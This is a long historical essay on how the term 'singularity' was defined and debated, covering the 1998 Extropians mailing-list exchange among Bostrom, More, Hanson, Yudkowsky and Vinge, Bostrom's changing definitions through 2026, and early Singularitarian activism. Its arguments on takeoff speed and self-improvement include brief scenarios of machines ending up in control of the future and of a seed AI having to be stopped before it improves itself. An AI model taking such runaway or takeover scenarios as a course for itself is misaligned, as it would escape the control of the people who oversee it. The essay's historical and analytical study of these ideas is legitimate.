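Bostrom thought Unpredictability should never have become a defining feature of the singularity because it created "a mental block". Unpredictability is the claim that nobody *can* know much about the world after the singularity. Anyone convinced of it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since no action now would have foreseeable effects later. Bostrom thought some things were foreseeable. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial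 fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economic rationality to explain part of their behaviour.

Bostrom also thought that forecasters could base predictions on the builders' values. People would create the superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its goals, and its technology would let it shape the world to fit those goals. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to settle into the arrangement that best serves one of those values. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because events that had started along one such course would stay on it to the end.

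The hypothesis depends on the assumption that builders will install the values they intend. Bostrom granted that a serious mistake could produce other values. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. If such mistakes are likely, a list of human values is a poor guide to the future. But even a superintelligence with that purpose would be predictable in one important respect, so this weakness is not enough to defend Unpredictability.

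### From human-level AI to superintelligence

More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned two assumptions he found in Vinge's scenario. The first was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. The second was that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks once a greater-than-human intelligence existed.

More objected to the quick jump, arguing that speed alone does not achieve much. He accepted that Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, would probably follow easily. But such a mind would still have to wait for experiments and slower collaborators, and its imagination and ability to handle long chains of reasoning would still be limited. He added that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not managed to produce a better kind of mind.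 A single AI might think faster than a single person, but a community of people can share the work. More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they cannot copy or rewrite a brain, whereas the builders of a human-level AI would have its program and could test thousands of altered versions. Dividing up work also helps only when people can do the parts at the same time. Still, the comparison shows that human-level ability alone would not make an AI improve faster than human researchers could improve it. Any such advantage must come from its being a program or from there being many copies of it.

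More doubted sudden change for economic reasons. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first. One superintelligence, or even a few, would not speed up the whole economy much. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence".

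Bostrom's message to the list on 8 September deals with exactly that exception. He wanted to argue for the singularity without assuming anything about how hard it is to write software more intelligent than a person. His argument has four steps:

1. In the first half of the twenty-first century, engineers build a general assembler.
2. With it they upload human minds and build computers fast enough to run them at high speed. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain.
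3. The best human minds, running on such computers, experience more than two thousand years in a day, and almost certainly design better computers in that time.
4. They control a molecular laboratory that works at molecular speed, so they do not have to wait for humans to carry out the tests. If they have enough raw materials, they build larger and faster computers to run on.

All this could happen in less than 24 hours, so Bostrom concluded that the singularity would come no later than uploading. His argument requires only human-level minds, as Solomonoff's equations did, and nobody has to write an AGI. A sceptic on the list replied that an upload might need a computer with a radically different architecture, in which case it might have to think at the same speed as everyone else.

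Bostrom's fourth step answers More's point about waiting for experiments, but the answer works only because the first step has already supplied the assembler. If fast minds arrive while laboratories and factories are still ordinary, most of More's delays remain. So the two disagree partly about which technology comes first, and neither had much evidence on that.

Yudkowsky denied that AI had to reach the human level before runaway self-improvement started. "An acorn is not a tree", he wrote, and a seed AI could be far less than human. Once it was good enough at improving itself, the process could take a fraction of a second. The machine would then pass through AGI on its way up, perhaps too quickly for anyone to notice. Yudkowsky stated this confidently and supported it with an analogy, but he did not estimate how good at improving itself a seed AI would have to be.

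### Harder tasks for smarter designers

Hanson attacked the idea that "smarter entities reproduce even smarter entities faster". He thought its proponents imagined a single engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round is quicker than the last and intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the task may get harder.

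A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the first 1% takes a year, and that the length of each later round is its difficulty divided by the engineer's intelligence, with both set at 1 to begin with:

| Difficulty of each further 1% | First doubling of intelligence | Second doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | about 50 years | about 25 years | infinite after 101 years |
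| Rises by 1% a round | about 70 years | about 70 years | exponential growth |
| Rises by 2% a round | about 100 years | about 200 years | roughly linear growth |

The engineer gets smarter without limit in all three cases, but only constant difficulty produces a singularity in the mathematical sense. If the task gets just 1% harder each time, the engineer's intelligence grows exponentially instead.

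Hanson drew evidence for rising difficulty from several fields. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so further schooling eventually adds less to a student's productivity. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain practice. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder", he wrote. He also argued from economics that a mind that calculates faster lowers some costs once, which raises output once but need not make it grow faster afterwards.

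Moore's law is the strongest example because it concerns the technology on which AI runs. It fits the middle row of the table, where difficulty rises about as fast as ability. But although the engineers behind it had better tools, their own minds did not improve, and nobody could manufacture more engineers. Hanson conceded part of this, since he expected growth spurts from the first easy modifications of uploads and from the end of biological limits on how fast "human" capital can reproduce.

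During the open discussion, Hanson turned to an argument from Yudkowsky's website. In that argument, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If computers as able as humans then take over the research, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware, and he doubted that twice as many researchers would halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and agreed that nothing justified continuing it for ever. He still held that progress would feed on itself once technology could increase intelligence. Both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth feed on themselves, and another contributor, Damien Sullivan, asked, "But would it be explosive,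 as opposed to exponential?"

### Walls and horizons

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the coming event "the Spike", reported in his comment that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg had distinguished three varieties of singularity:

- In the Transcension, people become more than human through augmentation or uploading, and turn into something completely different and unknowable.
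- At the Inflexion Point, progress that has followed the steep part of an S-shaped curve begins to slow down.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

Sandberg's three ideas do not match Bostrom's three claims. The Wall is close to Unpredictability, but the Transcension is a change in human beings themselves, and AI is not part of its definition. An S-shaped curve is steepest at its inflexion point, so Sandberg's Inflexion Point and Bostrom's Verticality could fall on the same date, although only the Inflexion Point implies that a slowdown follows. According to Broderick, Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because people use it to end discussion, much as believers use "It is the Will of God".

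Sandberg himself commented on a different subject, whether accelerating technology would let one group leave everyone else behind, and he thought this would be hard. Modern projects need specialists from many fields, so a group must be large enough to supply them if it is to keep developing alone. He guessed that the minimum size lay between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Nuclear weapons had not given the United States lasting control over everyone else, and he expected that a superintelligent AI would also appear among competing groups and early prototypes.

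Alexander Chislenko proposed replacing "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". A horizon depends on the observer and moves with the observer, so people would not all reach it on the same date. For most people, he wrote, it had already arrived, since they had no useful model of the technological society around them. He also distrusted extrapolation. Forecasters had looked first at population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed, and each time they had chosen a quantity that was about to peak. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he doubled his height every five years. More computing power would not be enough by itself. If researchers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, a millionfold gain in memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects". They would also need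 better design methods, which they would have to develop slowly or find a way to evolve.

Chislenko's objection affects the link between the singularity and AGI more than his change of name does. Vinge had based his predicted dates on hardware, but Chislenko distinguished having the hardware from being able to make a mind with it.

Other contributors denied that there would be a wall. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people have general languages and sciences of the mind. He expected the view of the future to fade gradually into fog, as it always has. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain, and that physical law limits any machine; special relativity gives good reason to think that no superintelligence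 will signal faster than light. These arguments work well against the claim that nothing about the future is knowable, but less well against the claim that much less is knowable than before.

### Vinge's replies

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that "a simple resistive term" removes the singularity from any equation. In the law dx/dt = kx², for instance, subtracting rx³ from the right-hand side makes x level off at k/r instead of reaching infinity. Vinge, who had never claimed that anything would become infinite, agreed at once that his version did not imply it. He told another contributor, Peter McCluskey, that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably that it suggested infinity.

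Vinge replied to Bostrom that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". This answers a large part of Bostrom's question, because it defines the singularity by superintelligence rather than speed. Vinge also agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity, since he still expected progress to level off without greater minds.

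Vinge still based his expectation of great speed on the analogy with evolution from his 1993 paper, in which faster "what if" trials bring faster progress. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the overall rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that the total power of computers was still too small to matter compared with that of human brains. Hanson answered that even once computers dominated, growth at the existing rate would mean a doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

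Finney's suggestion is a fair reply to Hanson's point about computers, because a small addition to a large total changes little. But it also means the historical record could not have confirmed Vinge's view, for which he offered only the analogy.

He moved some way towards his critics on unknowability. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" view increasingly plausible. He described a creature whose conscious mind might be hardly deeper than a human's, but which drew on an enormously more complicated inner society of lesser processes. It would seem to a person to have extraordinarily good intuition. He did not accept "horizon" as a replacement for "singularity". He wrote that a child includes the embryo it came from, but the change is so large that it seems wrong to say the embryo has merely passed a horizon.

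More had accepted human-level AI but doubted the step to superintelligence. Vinge replied that most people he spoke to found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, and he described how AI might fail to reach even the human level. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining the failure by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to software's maximum effectiveness, and a millionfold improvement would add only about twenty times that amount. Vinge did not claim that this law was true. He suggested watching how engineers built very large systems. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint, but if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods,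 he thought the singularity was likely. Today's neural networks, which learn most of their behaviour from data, are much closer to the biological methods.

This gave readers something to watch for, but it did not answer More's doubt.

### Whose singularity?

By the end of the first week, Hanson was losing control of the subject. Den Otter (1998), for example, wrote in *Singularity mailing list* that nanotechnology, AI, implants, intelligence augmentation and human-machine interfaces could play a major part. Hanson wanted to examine only Vinge's concept, to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". He considered Yudkowsky's analysis too unusual to stand in for Vinge's.

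Yudkowsky rejected the restriction in his reply of 11 September 1998. He regarded the singularity as a real event that happens to a civilisation, and Vinge as the person who had noticed it. "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity", he wrote. If the event came about through changes to human brains, his own detailed description of a seed AI would be irrelevant, however rational it had seemed. He added that his version shared three features with Vinge's (unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence and changes in the basic rules) and included a fourth, positive feedback, so most serious flaws in one would be flaws in the other.

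Yudkowsky was right that some objections apply to every version. As he argued, if large gains in intelligence are impossible, both his singularity and Vinge's are doubtful. But people can identify an event that has not happened only by describing it, and the descriptions on the list disagreed. A decade of rapid growth under human control would fit some of them and contradict others.

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge that reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence appeared to be a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The rest was open. The takeoff might be hard or soft, or there might be no singularity. Vinge also ranked the possibilities as he saw them that week:

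1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning large networks of small processes.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines together form a larger organism.

This list does not include a single AI built in a laboratory, though Vinge wrote elsewhere in the message that there was a high possibility of a hard takeoff with AI.

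Hanson replied about half an hour later, beginning "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion, but concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but these were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

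The verdict is slightly unfair, because it omits the claim that progress would become harder to understand, and because Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid change, though only an analogy. But it is right about the definition. The debate had removed infinity, verticality and complete unknowability from Vinge's concept and left only superhuman intelligence intact. This made the concept easier to defend but less informative, since a superhuman mind that took a century to change the world would still count as a singularity.

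The debate did not settle whether AGI would quickly bring about such a mind. Max More had argued that it might take decades or centuries, Yudkowsky that the runaway could start below the human level, and Bostrom that fast uploads would be enough. Their arguments rested on different assumptions about experiments, software and nanotechnology that nobody could test in 1998. None of the thirteen comments defined the singularity as the creation of AGI, and Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios could start without it. Despite the disagreement, Yudkowsky invited Extropians in 1999 to join a separate list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible.

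## Bostrom's definitions, 1997 to 2026

Bostrom complained in 1998 that writers used "singularity" for three different claims. His own use of the word shifted several times over the next decade, and in 2014 he stopped using it. His definition of superintelligence changed much less. He also continued to believe that human-level AI would lead fairly soon to superintelligence, a causal claim that doesn't depend on the word "singularity".

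### An intellect of any kind

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) called for a "philosophy of superintelligence" and defined superintelligence as a cognitive system that drastically outperforms the best present-day humans in every way, including wisdom, creative science and social skills. The system could be a classical AI program, a simulated neural network, a large computer network or brain tissue grown outside a skull. It could also be a human brain improved by drugs or closely joined to electronics.

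In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that he and others went on to repeat. His examples are a digital computer, a set of networked computers and cultured brain tissue. He no longer lists drugs and implants, but the definition still allows for superintelligence achieved through them.

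The new wording, "practically every field", is easier to satisfy than "every way", since a machine that was poor at one or two things could still qualify. It also omits "present-day", which had fixed the standard at the best people of the 1990s. The standard may now rise if people enhance their brains, as transhumanists hope they will, and a machine could then no longer count as superintelligent even though it had not become any worse.

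Companies and the scientific community do not count as superintelligences under this definition. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom denied that they are intellects, and pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Ten thousand copies of the engineer-machine, working together like a research institute, would presumably not count for the same reason. They might still speed up research enormously, as in Solomonoff's equations. Such a runaway would be a singularity if the word is defined by the speed of progress, but not if it requires a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

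### From brain-sized hardware to superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* sets out a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. Bostrom's argument moves from hardware as powerful as a brain to human-level AI, and then to superintelligence. He does not use the word "singularity".

He took the brain's computing power from two estimates. In his own, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Hans Moravec had started instead from the retina, whose work engineers already knew how to reproduce on a computer, and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². Bostrom used Moore's law to work out when the best machines would catch up:

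| Estimate of the brain's power | Speed doubles every 12 months | Speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second (retina) | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second (every synapse) | 2015 | 2024 |

He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but the dates differ by only 11 to 16 years because steady doubling soon covers that gap. The forecast therefore seems robust only as long as the doubling continues. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so both dates in the lower row depend on an extrapolation he did not trust.

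The 10¹⁴ operations in the upper row would be enough only if engineers could replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that needs much less computation. Bostrom conceded that if they had to build a whole brain before they could design these replacements, this reduction in computation would come only after somebody had built a human-level AI.

For the software, he proposed copying the brain's learning rules and then teaching the machine as people teach a child. This would be manageable if the cortex is a general learning device rather than thousands of specialised parts. He cited an experiment in which researchers redirected newborn ferrets' visual nerves to the hearing area of the brain, which then became sensitive to visual features. If one area can take over another's work, engineers may need to copy only a few learning rules and a fairly simple starting structure. His "wild guess"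 was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

The last stage links AGI to superintelligence. Bostrom expected a feedback loop like the one Good had described, but starting from AIs of human ability. He also expected funding to surge, because each further improvement would be worth so much. A new AI could copy the skills of an existing one without repeating its training, so achievements would accumulate faster than they do among people.

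Bostrom added an argument that doesn't depend on feedback. If chips double in speed every eighteen months, the same AI will think twice as fast after eighteen months and four times as fast after three years, even if nobody improves the software and the AI learns nothing new. A few more doublings produce what he called "weak superintelligence", which is equivalent to Vinge's "weak superhumanity".

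This part of the case is the best supported, but it establishes the least. Max More had already granted this point in 1998. He doubted that speed would soon lead to a better *kind* of mind, and faster chips would not resolve that doubt. Only the feedback argument could resolve it, but Bostrom gave that argument two sentences and did not discuss whether improvements would get harder to find.

Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, suggested that the line between a faster mind and a better one may not be sharp. A person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation a computer can. This is true when the person is given a procedure to follow, but the hard part of research is usually finding the procedure.

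Bostrom kept adding postscripts to the 1998 paper. In October 2005 he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain and within the predicted period, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This shows that the first stage can arrive without the second. It does not refute the argument, because the higher estimate for the brain was still far off and Bostrom had allowed for a delay.

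In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability at less than 50%. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he had put the probability of superintelligence within 40 years, or by about 2037, at more than 50%. The two estimates are only just compatible, but he had probably become more cautious.

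### The near-vertical curve of 2003

The Transhumanist FAQ has an entry on the singularity. The World Transhumanist Association, an international membership organisation, published version 2.1 of the FAQ in 2003 under Bostrom's name. Bostrom says on his website that the FAQ was an attempt at a broad consensus and that about a hundred people worked on it with him. The entry is therefore evidence of both his own opinion and what transhumanists of the time could agree on.

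Bostrom defines the singularity there as a hypothetical point at which technology develops so rapidly that "the progress-curve becomes nearly vertical". The world might then change almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. He says the most likely cause would be the creation of "some form of rapidly self-enhancing greater-than-human intelligence".

This claim makes the new intelligence the most likely cause of the singularity, so the two must be different things. That intelligence has to exceed the human level and improve itself rapidly. The engineer-machine does neither, so AGI is not the cause. It could at most be an earlier step, and the entry does not say that such a step is necessary. The entry lists Vinge's other routes to greater intelligence alongside AI.

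"Most likely" leaves room for other causes, and the FAQ contains a candidate. In its entry on nanotechnology, Bostrom expects automated factories that could double the world's stock of capital in a few hours or less, which already sounds nearly vertical. But he also writes that, once the first assembler exists, progress will be only as fast as the design of new things for it to make. A factory that can build anything still needs designs, which is a good reason to expect the main cause to be an intelligence. Bostrom doesn't make this connection in the FAQ, but it fits his 1998 view that nanotechnology alone would take years to transform the world.

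The FAQ entry associates the concept with Vinge but does not use his definition. Vinge considered superintelligence essential and very fast progress only a plausible side effect. The FAQ instead requires very fast progress but not superintelligence, so a superhuman mind that took fifty years to transform the world would not bring about a singularity.

The FAQ also separates speed from unpredictability. Bostrom reports the suggestion that a society after the singularity might be so alien that people can know nothing about it now, perhaps not even its physical limits, since some physical laws may be undiscovered. He replies that unpredictability is "logically distinct from abruptness of development" and needs its own argument. For example, a country that received a complete modern power grid overnight would change abruptly, but its neighbours could largely predict how.

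Bostrom later gave a reason to doubt that the distant future is always harder to predict than the near future. In the longer of two essays called *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he describes a traveller whose position one hour into her journey is very hard to predict, but whose position after five hours is easy to predict because she will have arrived. The example shows that an unpredictable period can have a predictable end. But the forecaster has to know the traveller's destination, so the example does not show that the singularity would have such an end.

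Bostrom says only that transhumanists "differ widely" on whether a singularity would happen at all. Almost all of those who expected one placed it in the twenty-first century. In the entry on superintelligence, he reports that many transhumanists, though not all, expected superintelligence in the first half of the century. A transhumanist could accept this forecast and still reject the singularity by expecting superintelligence to arrive or take effect gradually.

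### From event to hypothesis

In other papers of these years, Bostrom was more concerned with whether change would be gradual or sudden than with the word "singularity". In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000; published in *Futures* in 2003), he argued that human-level AI might well appear within fifty years and described what would follow. He predicted "with great confidence" that machines far smarter than any human would come next, though he was less sure how soon.

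His calculation again relied on hardware. If computers double in speed every two years, then fourteen years after machines first match the speed of human thought, seven doublings will have made them more than a hundred times faster. Better software could shorten that period. But on the hardware argument alone, an AGI built in 2040 would lead to minds a hundred times faster than ours in 2054, so the two events would need separate dates.

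Bostrom uses the word "singularity" under a different heading in the same paper, where he is far less confident. Citing Vinge, he attributes to "some authors" the speculation that machines designing their own successors will make progress so rapid that a superintelligence beyond human understanding appears within a short time. He then grants that returns may diminish once researchers have made the easy improvements, and sees "no clear way of predicting which way it will go". Hanson made essentially the same objection in 1998, and Bostrom thanks him, among others, for comments.

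By 2000 Bostrom had separated two claims that were usually made together. He was confident that human-level AI would lead to something greater, partly because this needed only faster chips. But he was undecided about the singularity, which needed the feedback to outpace the growing difficulty of the work. If the feedback was weak, AGI would lead to superhuman machines without a singularity.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, narrowed the meaning of "singularity" further. He thought getting from the AI of the time to human level would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might be very quick, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He called this possibility "the singularity hypothesis". He listed it separately from the claim that a superintelligence would build a more advanced one, so the hypothesis is only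 about how suddenly the first superintelligence arrives.

This definition uses human-level AI as the starting point for measuring the time to superintelligence. If the hypothesis is true, AGI and superintelligence arrive at nearly the same time; otherwise, AGI may still lead to superintelligence, but later. Bostrom cites Vinge's 1993 paper and the 1998 debate for the hypothesis, but the debate is a weak source for it, because Vinge refused there to make sudden change part of his concept.

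He also never showed that the last stage is the easier one. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, he had noted that evolution took only about two million years to turn humanoid apes into civilised humans, far less time than it took to produce the apes. He could have used that argument here, but evolution was not directed at producing a mind beyond the human level, so its speed is little evidence of how hard the next step is.

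Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, distinguished an older and a newer sense of "singularity". In the older sense, which he thought von Neumann was probably alluding to, ever faster technological change leads to some kind of discontinuity. "Nowadays", he wrote, the word often refers to a more specific prediction, that the creation of self-improving AI will at some point bring radical changes within a very short time. He also mentioned a religious version, which descends from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, but said that it had not caught on among transhumanists.

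The newer sense is also causal, because self-improving AI brings about the radical changes. Unlike the FAQ's definition, it makes AI part of the hypothesis. If enhanced humans drove progress to a near-vertical rate without AI, that would be a singularity under the FAQ's definition but would not confirm the newer hypothesis. Bostrom was describing how other people used the word, not changing his own position. By 2005, the usage he saw around him had narrowed towards machines.

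Bostrom credited Good with the first clear statement of the newer hypothesis, although the passage he quoted does not specify how quickly the explosion would happen. The quotation also stops just before Good's condition that the machine must be docile. This omission is strange because in the FAQ Bostrom had called making superintelligence beneficial the "paramount question". He added that transhumanists still disagreed about the singularity, and that some thought it more probable that progress in AI would never lead to any very sudden and dramatic changes.

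By 2009 Bostrom was keeping some distance from the word "singularity". In the shorter *The Future of Humanity*, he used it once, in quotation marks, for Ray Kurzweil's prediction from exponential trends. Four pages later he gave his own view that once AI matches the human mind in general reasoning, superintelligence is "likely to follow swiftly" from better software and hardware. He cited Vinge's singularity paper for this but did not use the term.

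In 2009 the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. In a short answer titled *Superintelligence*, like his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that he could not say whether "human-level artificial general intelligence" would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He thought the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker. He used "the singularity hypothesis", again in quotation marks, for "one type of scenario", in which a seed AI sets off an intelligence explosion and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours.

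Bostrom thought the transition would be of pivotal significance whether it was "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar", with many machines and owners instead of one. In his view, AGI would probably lead to superintelligence, which would change everything, and the singularity was one way AGI could lead there. Showing that a seed AI could not undergo an intelligence explosion within weeks would therefore refute the singularity hypothesis, but not Bostrom's main claim.

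### Giving up the word

Bostrom drops the term "singularity" in the first chapter of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). People had used it in too many confused senses, he writes, and it had acquired an almost religious aura of technological utopia. Since most of these meanings had nothing to do with his argument, he preferred more exact terms. He had also complained about the confused usage in 1998, but then he asked for an agreed definition, and by 2014 he no longer thought the word worth keeping.

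Bostrom kept Good's term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway process. He called its starting point "human-level machine intelligence", which he defined as a machine's ability to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. He and Vincent Müller used the same definition in their survey of AI researchers. This definition is close to the median-human standard for AGI.

He called the passage from one to the other a "takeoff", which was slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. This changed the question from whether there would be a singularity to how fast the takeoff would be. The FAQ had defined the singularity by its speed, so a transition that took thirty years would not have counted as one. It would count as a slow takeoff, and could still end with machines in control of the future.

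Bostrom expressed it as a ratio:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" that people and machines apply to improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose the system does most of the work on itself, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If R falls as 1/I, the right-hand side contains I², and intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. The equation doesn't determine how R behaves as the system improves, and this is what a believer in a fast takeoff and a sceptic like Hanson disagree about.

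In the book, Bostrom kept his 1998 claim about superintelligence almost unchanged and presented his separate claim about speed as an estimate. He argued that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, and compared progress in AI to a train that is unlikely to stop at the station called Humanityville. He had rejected the third claim, total unpredictability, from the start, and the book's subject, how to prepare for superintelligence, requires that some of what happens be predictable.

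In the book, Bostrom loosened his definition to include "collective superintelligence", a system of many lesser minds whose overall performance far exceeds anything that exists now. He listed better networks and organisations among the possible routes to superintelligence. In 1998 he had excluded the scientific community because it was not an intellect. He still did not count today's science as superintelligent, but under the looser definition a large enough and well enough organised body of human-level minds could be. This shortens the step from AGI, because people could take it by making many copies of an AGI and organising them well, without designing anything smarter.

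Bostrom did not return to the old vocabulary in the titles or main concepts of his later work. *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024) supposes that superintelligence arrives and things go well, and asks what people would then live for. Its central term is "technological maturity", a condition in which civilisation has nearly all the control over nature that it could ever attain. The idea is close to a conjecture in his longer 2009 essay that, if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, whichever they pursue first.

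Technological maturity resembles a singularity in that human life would be hardly recognisable afterwards. But it is defined only by a level of capability, so a civilisation could reach it ten years after AGI or ten thousand.

"AGI" became more prominent in his papers on policy, where it refers to something that companies are trying to build. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting people and governments worldwide own shares in the firms that develop it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the risk of catastrophe against the deaths from age and disease that a superintelligence might prevent. Under many of its assumptions, the best course for people alive today is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

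That advice makes sense only if there is time to pause between AGI and the upheaval. In 2009, Bostrom used "the singularity hypothesis" to mean a scenario in which a seed AI undergoes an intelligence explosion within hours. In that scenario, the developers would have to stop the machine before it began to improve itself. If the takeoff lasts months or years, the date of the upheaval depends partly on what people decide to do once they have AGI.

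## The Singularity Institute, AGI researchers and Kurzweil, 2000 to 2024

Around 2000, a few of the transhumanists who had debated the singularity began trying to bring it about through AI. Other researchers, some from the same circle, adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" and organised a research field around it. Ray Kurzweil's books then made "the singularity" familiar to a large public. He uses the term for a change he expects sixteen years after human-level AI.

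### From believer to builder

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky narrowed the meaning. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, he recalled that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and defined it "to involve activism".

In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky defined a singularitarian as "a friend of the Singularity". He described the singularity as a drastic global change brought about by greater-than-human intelligence, but was willing to count people who defined it by accelerating progress instead. Neither definition mentions AI, so someone who worked on brain implants for the sake of the singularity would have qualified.

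In practice the movement concentrated on AI. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000, the same day as the principles, and a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in May. On 27 July he and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose name combined the goal, the singularity, with one means of reaching it, artificial intelligence.

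Yudkowsky had already given a reason for preferring AI in his essay "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996. He thought either a true AI or an enhanced human could start the process, but enhanced humans would have to design and raise the next generation of enhanced humans, whereas an AI could reprogram itself directly. The essay opens with the argument from ever shorter doublings that Hanson later attacked. Yudkowsky calculated that the doublings would end in a singularity in 2021 and added that he would like to bring it about sooner. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes this opening in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book, and notes that Yudkowsky has since repudiated parts of the essay.

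Followers described the programme more crudely. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated introduction from the movement's early years, calls the singularity "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast" and describes AI as the shortest way to it. In this account, AGI causes the singularity. Programmers first write a generally intelligent AI and teach it to design processors. It designs one twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, designs the next in half the time, and so on.

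Worley's loop reaches infinity only if making a chip takes no time. Suppose the first design takes two years and a factory needs three months to make each new processor, however fast its designer thinks. Ten doublings then take about six and a half years instead of four, and each later doubling takes about three months, so growth is only exponential. Worley brings in nanotechnology to speed up manufacturing, so his singularity needs another invention besides AGI. Even a very fast assembler would leave some delay in each round.

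Worley reports that singularitarians' forecast dates were all before about 2030, and that most of them agreed a disaster had probably prevented it if nothing had happened by then. This leaves out the possibility that general intelligence is hard to program. Worley considers that possibility elsewhere, and suggests that by 2040 people could, as a last resort, use a genetic algorithm to try all possible code until they found a suitable AI. Nobody could literally try all possible code, since there are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are only a thousand bits long.

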